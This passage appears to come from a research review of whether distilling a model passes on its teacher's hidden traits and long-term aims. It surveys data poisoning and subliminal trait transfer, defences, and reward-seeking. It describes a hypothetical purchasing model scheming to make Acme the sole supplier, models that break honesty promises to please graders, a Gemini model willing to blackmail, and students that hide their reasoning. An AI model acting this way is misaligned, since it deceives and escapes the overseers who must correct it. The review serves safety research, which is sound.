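Other experiments show that selection alone can be sufficient. Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, developed a method that starts with an ordinary dataset where each prompt $x$ has a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. It scores each pair by how much a system prompt $s$, such as one expressing a love of owls, strengthens a model's preference for the first answer:

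$$w = \log\frac{p(y^+ \mid x, s)}{p(y^- \mid x, s)} - \log\frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p(y^- \mid x)}$$

A student then trains on the pairs with the highest scores. Nobody wrote these answers with owls in mind, but *Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a 2026 forum post, reports that training on the top 5% of pairs was enough to make a small model favour owls. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* used the same method for sycophancy and misalignment. The targeted trait increased in all five students, four of which were unrelated to the model that scored the pairs.

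A safety filter doesn't select for a trait in this way. But if a developer asks the teacher to pick out its own best answers, the purchasing model could prefer answers that suit its plans for Acme, so a separate model should do the grading. The developer could also ask for new answers to each prompt until one passes, so that every kind of task keeps its original share of the data. This would still leave some selection among the answers to each prompt.

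### Defences that change the data

Prasanna and colleagues measured how much of a useful skill each of several defences preserved and how much of an unwanted trait it blocked. The teacher was a Qwen model with a system prompt that made it express love for owls, wolves or elephants. The student, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, was worse at mathematics than the teacher. It trained on the teacher's answers to prompts that were 60% general requests and 40% olympiad mathematics problems, after filters had removed anything related to the animal.

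| Defence | Names the teacher's animal | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Student before distillation | 1% | 40% |
| No defence beyond the filters | 34% | 77% |
| 1,000 examples, each used 16 times | 2% | About the same as with no defence |
| Rewriting the prompts | 22% | 78% |
| Rewriting the answers in chunks | 11% | 73% |
| Rewriting each answer as a whole | 5% | 53% |

The figures are averages over the three animals. About 15% of the gain in mathematics came from learning the required answer format.

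Rewriting whole answers nearly eliminated the preference, but the student kept only about a third of its gain in mathematics. The Llama model that did the rewriting often shortened long solutions and so lost much of the teacher's reasoning. Rewriting a few paragraphs at a time preserved most of the gain. Rewriting only the prompts did not reduce accuracy but left about two thirds of the preference.

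Rewriting the training data does not reliably remove a teacher's traits. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), Draganov, Dur and colleagues trained students on short, filtered answers from teachers that had been told to favour a particular person, country or religion. When another model rewrote every answer, the rate at which one student named Ronald Reagan as its favourite fell from 78% to 24%, but in the United Kingdom experiment the corresponding rate rose from 36% to 52%. A filter given the exact trait to look for flagged at most 6% of the examples, and the traits largely survived that filtering too. The choice of rewriter also matters, since Bozoukov and colleagues found that a biased model can pass on its own bias by paraphrasing data from another source.

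Repeating examples gave the best result in the comparison. Every student saw 16,000 examples in total, but in this condition they were 1,000 different examples used 16 times each. Prasanna and colleagues suggest that repetition leads the student to memorise particular wordings, so it learns less from faint patterns across the whole dataset. They are unsure whether repetition would work for more complicated traits.

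*Subliminal learning happens at every rank* supports part of this explanation. A student trained on 10,000 number lists 40 times each acquired a weaker preference for cats than one trained on 25,800 lists twice each, even though it trained on nearly eight times as many lists counting repeats. But repetition increased transfer when it added to the amount of training. A developer should therefore limit the total amount of training as well as the number of different examples.

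Greenblatt expects that preserving the skills of a very capable teacher could take a huge number of examples, and a large dataset gives a weak signal more chance to get through. Earlier studies found that animal preferences did not transfer when all of a student's weights were trained, but the forum post reports that they do transfer under the same kind of training with up to a million different number lists.

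Prasanna and colleagues also replaced 5%, 10% or 20% of the teacher's answers with the student's own, which had no animal bias. This reduced both the student's animal preference and its gain in mathematics, so it was no better than distilling less.

The comparison used an animal preference as a stand-in for misalignment. Part of what the student model picked up may have been only a tendency to mention the animal. A long-term aim would be more complicated and might depend on the planning skills the developer wanted to keep.

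### Asking for the trait during training

Inoculation prompting adds a request for the unwanted trait to the training prompts and omits it afterwards. If the training prompt tells the student model to love owls, the student can match an owl-loving teacher without learning to love owls by default.

Prasanna and colleagues tried six training prompts, including meaningless text, a statement that the model loved animals, a statement that it loved Hedwig (a fictional owl), the word "owl" repeated three times, and a statement that it loved owls. The more precisely the prompt identified the preference, the less of it remained after training. Gains in mathematics hardly changed. The most specific prompt almost paraphrased the prompt that had given the teacher its preference, so this is an unusually easy case.

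In the experiment on honest coding answers, the teacher had an instruction to cheat and the student did not, so the student had to change its default behaviour to match the teacher's reasoning. Inoculation works in the opposite way, by giving the student the missing instruction.

Describing an unwanted trait in the training prompt doesn't necessarily stop the student from learning it. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained models on insecure code with a prompt that called them malicious and evil. The models rarely behaved badly without a system prompt, but a short prompt saying that they were evil easily brought the bad behaviour back. Even a prompt saying that they wrote secure code brought back some of it. A student trained this way to avoid an aim could therefore still pursue it if part of its instructions resembled the training prompt.

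The method has had mixed results against reward hacking. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that it reduced the broader misalignment that reward hacking can cause, while *Steering RL Training* found that it gave only modest and highly variable protection against learning to hack.

The main difficulty with a hidden aim is knowing what to name in the prompt. Describing the student as having some secret goal might be too vague, just as describing it as loving animals was too vague to block a love of owls. A developer could first distil a test student, ask it about its goals, and use its answers to write the prompt for a second student. But students in the quirk study often got the general topic right and missed important details. A prompt describing the student as liking Acme might block a bias towards Acme without blocking a plan to make it the only supplier.

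### Limiting how the student changes

Some defences leave the data alone and restrict what the student learns from it. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, added a penalty for moving away from the base model:

$$L = L_{\text{seq}} + \lambda(t)\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{base}} \,\|\, \pi_S\big)$$

The penalty's weight, λ, stayed at 1 for the first of three passes through the data and then fell gradually to zero. The researchers tested the penalty on five small models, which they trained on mathematics solutions from teachers with a favourite animal. Ordinary training raised the probability of naming the animal by 3.3 percentage points on average, and training with the penalty raised it by 0.9. The average gain in mathematics was almost the same, at 22.2 points with the penalty and 23.0 without it, although one model lost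 about a fifth of its gain. Applying the penalty late in training worked less well, perhaps because the student had already begun to acquire the preference.

A developer can use this penalty without knowing what trait to look for. But it applies only to the student's predictions on the training data, so an aim that barely changed those predictions would be penalized very little.

A developer who does know the trait can use a more targeted restriction. Liu, Dong and Fan (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, limited how far training could move the student along an internal direction linked to the trait. This reduced malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of performance on the main task.

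Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, found a way to identify the change in a student's weights that carries an inherited trait, without knowing what the trait is. They looked for a change that appeared consistently across different datasets from the same teacher, assuming that task-specific changes would vary. They could then strengthen this change to see what the trait was, or remove it. The method worked for animal preferences. If a far-sighted teacher used a planning skill in every task, that skill might also appear consistently, and the method might remove it or fail to separate it from the long-term aim.

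### Narrow tasks and open-ended tasks

Prasanna and colleagues included general requests in their comparison because mathematics answers alone did not pass on a substantial animal preference. They suggest that mathematics leaves a teacher too little freedom in how it answers, citing Draganov and colleagues.

Draganov and colleagues had a language model rate prompts by how many answers would be acceptable. For example, a request for a story has many acceptable answers, while a request to convert 15°C to Fahrenheit has only one. They then collected answers from a teacher model that favoured Catholicism and removed any that referred to Catholicism. A student model trained on 5,000 answers to the most open-ended prompts named Catholicism as its favourite religion more than half the time, compared with less than 20% of the time for a student trained on 5,000 answers to moderately open-ended prompts.

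One possible explanation is that a teacher's bias has more chances to affect a response when the teacher has more choices to make. Suppose a long email contains 20 places where either of two words would do, and the bias shifts each choice from 50:50 to 55:45. Each place adds about 0.005 to $D(x)$, the average evidence for the trait in one response, so the whole email adds about 0.1. Thirty such emails would favour the biased teacher over a neutral one by about 20 to 1. If the email may contain only a price, both teachers write the same thing, so no number of emails would provide evidence of the bias.

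Constrained answers may still carry some of the trait. When Draganov and colleagues trained a student on equal numbers of open-ended and constrained answers from the biased teacher, the student picked up the trait much more strongly than when they replaced the constrained answers with ones from an unbiased teacher. Commenters on the team's post *Phantom Transfer and the Basic Science of Data Poisoning* suggested instead that the unbiased answers counteracted the bias and the constrained ones didn't. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

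In the quirk study, students trained only on the most open-ended requests described their quirks somewhat more often, especially the quirks that otherwise transferred poorly.

A narrow or short task can still allow many different answers. Continuing a list of random numbers is about as narrow as a task can be, but almost any number is acceptable, and many experiments have passed traits through such lists. A one-line request to recommend a supplier is also fairly open. A developer who wants to limit transfer should therefore consider how many different answers a task allows, not only its topic or length.

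The result for mathematics may not hold when the teacher and student share a base model. Prasanna and colleagues used a Qwen teacher and a Llama student, so the preference probably had to pass through associations that different models share, such as those between certain writing styles and certain animals. Models with the same starting weights also share accidental associations. When Yanagisawa and colleagues used the same base model for both, mathematics solutions did pass on animal preferences, with an increase of 13.3 percentage points in a Gemma model. Cloud and colleagues had also found that correct mathematical reasoning could pass on misalignment. Written solutions can vary widely in wording and order of steps, even when only one final answer is correct.

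The safest data would probably be final answers in a fixed format. For example, the purchasing model could extract the price, quantity and delivery date from each quote and write nothing else. The developer should train the student on this text rather than on the teacher's probabilities, which can reveal more about the teacher.

Training the student only on bare answers would limit what it could learn, because much of a teacher's skill lies in its reasoning. But in tasks such as chess, where the correct answer depends on looking far ahead, even a single move in a fixed format can teach a student to act with the future in mind.

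## How the choice of student affects what it inherits

Two students can learn different things from the same data. A developer who wants a teacher's skills without its long-term aims therefore has to decide which model to train, what limits to place on it, and what further training to give it.

### A shared base model

Prasanna and colleagues tried three student models in their study of hidden quirks. Other researchers had made the 14 teachers from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. Under the most demanding prompt, the teachers described their own quirks in 22% of answers.

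| Student | Relation to the teachers | Answers that described the quirk |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | Same base model, same later training | 65% |
| Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | Same base model, different later training | 63% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Different base model, much smaller | 18% |

Changing the training that turns a base model into an assistant made almost no difference. The drop to 18% is harder to interpret because the last student differs in both size and base model. A smaller network can't have the same starting weights as a larger one, so the clearest way to separate the two effects would be to test a 70-billion-parameter student from another developer. The small students may also have acquired some quirks without being able to describe them.

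Before this result, Prasanna and colleagues proposed distilling a suspect model into an unrelated, weaker one and questioning the student. They now suggest using a version of the suspect model saved before reinforcement learning as the student, because hidden traits seem to pass more readily to a student with the same base. A developer who wants to leave those traits behind therefore has a reason to choose a different base.

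### Traits that cross between model families

Some traits still transfer when the student has a different base model from the teacher. In Prasanna and colleagues' comparison of defences, animal preferences passed from a Qwen teacher to a Llama student. The researchers suspect this happened because these preferences are much simpler than a quirk. Draganov and colleagues report that their method of planting traits works regardless of which model writes the data and which model trains on it.

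The evidence from Dang and colleagues is less clear. They trained three Qwen2.5-7B students on filtered plans from a Llama teacher that tended to delete things. The students chose a destructive action first on 35.4%, 3.6% and 37.4% of ambiguous tasks, an average of 25.5%, compared with 16.2% for the original Qwen model. That average increase of 9.3 percentage points is smaller than the 15.2-point increase that the plans' short format alone seems to have caused in the Llama control students. The researchers report no such control for Qwen, so the format might explain its increase too.

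A second test gave a stronger result. The Llama teacher had learned to choose `chmod`, a command that changes who can use a file, first, even when other commands would do. Its students trained only on system-monitoring plans that did not mention `chmod`. The Qwen student's rate of choosing it first rose from 0% to 45%, and a Llama student's rose from 5% to 30%, while a control Llama student stayed at 5%. The test used only 20 tasks, and the researchers treat it as evidence that the effect exists, not of its size.

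Simplicity alone doesn't explain which traits pass between model families. A love of owls is a very simple trait, yet it usually failed to pass between families through lists of numbers. The attitudes to harm in Tang and Yen's experiment were more complicated, but they passed from a Qwen teacher to Granite and Ministral students through ordinary science answers.

It may matter more whether different models interpret the training text the same way. Qwen and Llama probably interpret a cautious tone similarly, but an accidental link between owls and the number 087 may exist in only one of them. Yet the quirk teachers also wrote ordinary answers, and their small Llama students still described the quirks far less often. Perhaps those answers conveyed only part of each quirk. A cheerful reply can teach any student to be cheerful, but it doesn't show that the student should become more cheerful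 over a conversation.

If this is right, a student from another model family could learn the purchasing model's warm tone towards Acme without learning its plan to make Acme the only supplier. It might still learn the plan if the training emails included enough of the choices that the plan affects.

### A smaller student

Dang and colleagues found no consistent relationship between a student model's size and the transfer of a hidden trait. The table shows how often models chose a destructive action first when they wrote a plan in a single turn.

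| Teacher | Student | Student before training | Student after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | Llama 8B | 1.2% | 35.5% |
| Llama 8B | Llama 3B | 3.6% | 16.6% |
| Llama 3B | Llama 3B | 3.6% | 10.7% |
| Llama 3B | Llama 8B | 1.2% | 16.0% |
| Qwen 14B | Qwen 14B | 3.8% | 33.1% |
| Qwen 32B | Qwen 32B | 6.6% | 22.8% |

Some of these increases may again come from the format of the plans. But even the smallest student, when it could investigate and act over eight turns, destroyed something in 40.9% of episodes after training, compared with 25.0% before.

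Limited capacity might be more likely to stop a student from inheriting an aim that rarely affects the teacher's answers. Suppose knowing about the plan for Acme would reduce the student's loss by 3 on one email in a thousand, or 0.003 per email on average. Learning more about how invoices are worded might reduce it by 0.01 on every email, so a student without room for both would reach a lower loss by learning the wording. For the same reason, it might fail to learn rare skills that the developer wants. A general liking for Acme would probably survive, because it helps a little with every email.

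A weaker student may also be worse at hiding whatever it inherits. Prasanna and colleagues use this in an argument they call the distillation double bind. If the teacher's misalignment passes to a weak student, the developer can detect it there and learn something about the teacher. If it doesn't pass, the developer gains a more capable model that is still safe. The argument fails if the student inherits both the misalignment and enough skill to conceal it. They tested parts of the argument separately but not the double bind itself. They warn that a student with an undetected aim would be especially dangerous if developers trusted it to monitor other models.

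Greenblatt considers a different kind of student, with about as many parameters as the teacher, because the goal is to recover nearly all of the teacher's skills. Such a student would probably also have the capacity to inherit the teacher's aims.

### Starting from random weights

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) studied how a student's starting weights affect what it keeps. Unlearning means removing a capability, such as knowledge that could help someone build a weapon, from a trained model. Most existing methods only suppress the capability, and a little more training brings it back.

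The researchers trained a small model (100 million parameters) on equal amounts of English and Korean text. They trained another on only the English half and used it as an ideal teacher that had never learned Korean. Two students then learned to match this teacher's probabilities on text in both languages. One student started as the bilingual model and the other from random weights.

In one experiment, researchers distilled a teacher that had never learned Korean into two students, a bilingual model that knew Korean and a model with random weights. Both students came to match the teacher almost perfectly. The researchers then trained all three models on Korean for 500 steps, using several learning rates and recording the fastest learning. The formerly bilingual student recovered its Korean quickly, while the other student learned at about the same speed as the teacher. The same thing happened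 in arithmetic, with multiplication and division in place of Korean. Near-identical answers therefore don't show that two models have the same hidden abilities.

A developer usually won't have a teacher that never learned the unwanted capability. Lee and colleagues next took the bilingual model, suppressed its Korean with one of three standard methods, and distilled it into a student with random starting weights. The student resisted relearning Korean much better than its teacher did, and in some cases almost as well as a model trained only on English.

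This worked less well when the suppression was poor. In arithmetic, the weakest method left the teacher with 6.8% accuracy on the unwanted problems and only 62% on the wanted ones, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the best method. In a separate trial, the researchers suppressed a small model's ability to write children's stories about trees. Its student still relearned the ability easily, presumably because the teacher's probabilities contained information about trees even when its stories did not.

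Training from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and using distillation to repair it. They call this method UNDO. The student's starting weights are

$$\theta_{\text{student}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is a set of random weights, α sets how much of the old model to erase, and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, each weight keeps 40% of its old value and gains a small random amount. The student then trains on the suppressed model's outputs until it recovers at least 95% of that model's performance on the wanted tasks, or has gone through the pretraining data once.

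A higher α gave more protection but required more training. The amount of noise mattered less, and shrinking the weights without adding noise also worked. UNDO gave about half the protection of retraining on filtered data while using roughly 30% of the compute. At its strongest setting, it matched the protection of retraining with 60–80% of the compute, and the developer needed to label only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

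UNDO worked less well on Gemma-2-2B, a larger model, with knowledge related to dangerous weapons. It made that knowledge harder to relearn but lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 4.88% on average, and other methods achieved a similar trade-off. The researchers think they did too little distillation, since they used only 0.015% as much data as the model's original pretraining.

### Why an aim may behave differently from a skill

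These experiments removed skills, and an aim might be harder to keep out of the student. Lee and colleagues first suppressed the skill in the teacher, so the teacher's outputs showed little of it. A developer who doesn't know about an aim can't suppress it this way, so it may continue to affect the teacher's answers.

Korean also takes a great deal of text to learn, whereas a capable student already has the concept of a supplier and can plan, so it may need to learn very little to start favouring Acme. If so, removing an inherited aim from the student's weights would not make the aim slow to relearn.

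One of the researchers was similarly cautious when asked whether distillation would preserve alignment. The researcher thought that good behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, would probably transfer and might become more robust. The researcher was less sure what would happen to a tendency to scheme or a misaligned goal, partly because it isn't clear how these develop, and also worried that misalignment could emerge in later training.

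Random starting weights would still remove one route for an aim. The student would not share the accidental connections that seem to let models with the same starting weights learn traits from unrelated data. For an aim that the teacher acquired during reinforcement learning, the main options compare roughly as follows:

| Student starts from | Could the aim already be in its weights? | Shares the teacher's accidental connections? | Cost |
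|---|---|---|---|
| The finished teacher | Yes | Yes | Lowest |
| The teacher's base model | Probably not | Yes | Low |
| Another developer's model | Not this teacher's aim | Mostly not | Higher |
| Random weights | No | No | Highest |

The base model is an attractive student because it can recover the skills the teacher gained from reinforcement learning with little compute. Reproducing everything the teacher learned in pretraining takes much more. Greenblatt was unsure whether developers could distil GPT-4.5, a large OpenAI model, into an equally good base model with even a fifth of the original training compute. UNDO might offer a compromise, but Lee and colleagues did not test it on a model with an aim.

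### Limits on memory, context and actions

A developer can also restrict what the student sees and does. The purchasing student might read one email at a time, take one action in response, and remember nothing when it reads the next. Such limits can make a long plan harder to carry out, but they may not remove the student's disposition to pursue it.

When the present state contains everything relevant to the future, a far-sighted agent can find its best action without remembering earlier steps. For example, the chess students trained on Stockfish's estimates choose each move from the current position, yet their moves together produce a winning game.

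A student needs memory to pursue a long-term aim when its current input leaves out something the aim depends on. If the purchasing student has told one manager that Acme's prices are about to rise and another that they are about to fall, it can't stay consistent with each of them without a record of what it said. A short context also stops it from making each email slightly warmer than the last, if it can't see the earlier emails. But an email often quotes the messages before it, and the student might be able to store information elsewhere. If it adds "check with Acme first" to the company's supplier database, every later copy of the student will read that instruction. To enforce a memory limit, the developer would have to control what the student can write as well as what it can remember.

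Limiting the student to one action per email doesn't help much if that action could be signing a ten-year contract or running a program that places orders every week. It would be safer to restrict the available actions and require a person to approve those with lasting effects.

The available actions can greatly affect behaviour. Dang and colleagues varied how many harmless alternatives appeared alongside the destructive options. With one alternative, the student of the deleting teacher chose destruction first 82.7% of the time, compared with 77.2% for the original model. With ten, the rates were 37.1% and 1.4%. Adding alternatives made both models safer, but it also made the student's inherited tendency much easier to see. Removing the destructive tools would have prevented deletion completely, but the student might have started deleting again if someone restored them.

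Low capacity is different because it limits what the student's weights can contain. *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety* (Nayebi, 2026) describes a theorem by Richens and collaborators about agents that can observe their whole environment and always act the same way in the same situation. If such an agent performs well enough on every goal in a sufficiently rich family of multi-step tasks, it must contain a world model, meaning a good estimate of how the environment responds to its actions. A network too small to hold a world model therefore can't perform that well on all of those tasks. But a student doesn't need such broad competence to pursue one aim, and in simple cases always taking the same action may be enough. The theorem also doesn't address which aims an agent has.

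A developer could separate the two effects by lifting the student's limits in a test, giving it memory and a longer context. If it then starts working towards Acme's dominance, the limits were only preventing it from acting on an aim it already had.

### Students that reason out of sight

Many models reason in words before they answer, which gives developers a chance to notice a plan. Future models might instead reason mostly in internal numbers that people can't read, sometimes called neuralese. No one appears to have directly tested whether students that reason this way inherit aims more easily.

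Greenblatt expects that if neuralese is by far the most efficient way to reason, distilling a teacher that uses it would take more data, because the readable outputs would leave out more of what the student has to learn. This might make the aim harder to pass on, but it would also have that effect on the skills. Prasanna and colleagues tested only models that answer without separate reasoning. They expect their method of questioning students to work when reasoning is readable, but think it could fail when it isn't. A teacher might then pass on both its aim and the tendency to hide it without producing evidence a person could check. A teacher that could control the faint patterns in its outputs might also withhold the ones that would expose it.

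### Reinforcement learning after distillation

A student that doesn't inherit its teacher's long-term aim during distillation may still acquire it later. Developers often want to improve a student further with reinforcement learning, which rewards success regardless of what produced it.

Greenblatt describes how reinforcement learning could bring back scheming that a developer had removed. Suppose the student only imitates a scheming teacher, and the developer removes the imitation by training the student on text from people or a harmless model. A small amount of reinforcement learning might then restore the student's skills. But the student still knows how to imitate the teacher, which was very capable, so rewarding more capable behaviour could push the student back towards acting like the teacher, including scheming.

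The developer might reduce this risk by labelling each piece of training text as coming from either the potentially misaligned teacher or a harmless but weaker source. Reinforcement learning would then use only the harmless label, in the hope that the student would become more capable without returning to the teacher's character. Greenblatt suggests trying this proposal first on comparable but less dangerous cases.

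A trait can become more common without causing success. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this in a small artificial example where the reward depended only on the quality of an action. A trait that tended to accompany high-quality actions spread, and a trait that accompanied poor ones declined. Acme might, for example, offer large discounts to make a customer dependent on it. If the developer rewarded the purchasing student for savings each quarter, favouring Acme would earn more reward, and training could strengthen a bias towards Acme that was very weak after distillation.

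In a simple model of reinforcement learning, even a weak initial bias towards a behaviour can grow until the behaviour is common. Each update multiplies the odds of the behaviour by $e^{\eta d}$, where $d$ is its advantage in reward and $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $\eta d = 0.1$, a behaviour that starts in one answer in a thousand reaches half of all answers after about 69 updates. One that starts in one answer in a million takes about 138, so making the behaviour a thousand times rarer at the start only doubles the number of updates needed.

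In practice, rarity provides more protection than this, because training can reinforce only what the student does. In 100,000 sampled answers, a one-in-a-million behaviour has about a 10% chance of appearing. *Trait Hitchhiking* notes that in the extreme case, where none of the possible actions displays a trait, the trait can't become more or less common, however closely it is linked to reward.

### New aims from later training

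Reinforcement learning could also give the student an aim its teacher never had. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied whether models learn to please their grader, the automated process that scores their answers in training. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training and trained copies of each version on invented documents. Some copies learned that the grader rewarded finishing a task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and others learned the reverse.

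In one test, the model could finish its task only by breaking a promise to be honest:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed preference changed the earlier version's rate by 16 percentage points and the later version's by 78. Højmark and colleagues found a similar upward trend on average across 14 coding tests.

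This tendency may be hard to train away. A model that correctly guesses what its grader wants earns as much reward as one that wants to do the task well, so training does not favour the second. Adding more kinds of training tasks, the usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong lesson, may not help, because guessing what the grader wants works on many kinds of task. In the toy model of *Physics of RL*, enough variety makes reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out rarer. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework to measure the pressures that make traits more common in training, which could help researchers test such arguments.

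None of this shows that reward-seeking is inevitable. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce the effect in Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. Højmark and colleagues did not study distilled students.

Seeking reward is not necessarily a long-term aim. A model might want the grader's approval for its own sake, or it might seek approval now to protect some later goal, and the o3 experiment doesn't show which. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a reason to expect the first, similar to Cohen and Hutter's argument about a schemer's unused parameters. A schemer seeks reward only while this serves its long-term goal, and the extra reasoning this requires may gradually disappear if training never uses it, leaving a model that simply seeks reward. Reinforcement learning on short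 tasks could therefore weaken an inherited long-term aim while creating the separate problem of reward-seeking. Training on tasks where long-term planning earns more reward would give the student more use for such an aim.

Later training can also improve a student. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios designed to encourage beneficial traits improved behaviour on dozens of tests, including in areas the training did not cover. Ordinary fine-tuning on another model's answers may help too. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, studied a version of Google's Gemini that was confused about the date and willing to blackmail in a contrived test. They traced both traits largely to the model that had written its fine-tuning answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed these traits,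 but leaving the prompts out did not. This suggests that replacing bad examples with good ones from another teacher can work better than only removing them.

A developer who plans to train the student with reinforcement learning should therefore test it for long-term aims before and after that training. It would also help to give the same training to a control student whose teacher had no such aim. If only the first student begins working towards Acme's dominance, it probably inherited something through distillation that the later training brought out. If both do, the reinforcement learning is probably responsible, and choosing a different student would not have prevented it.
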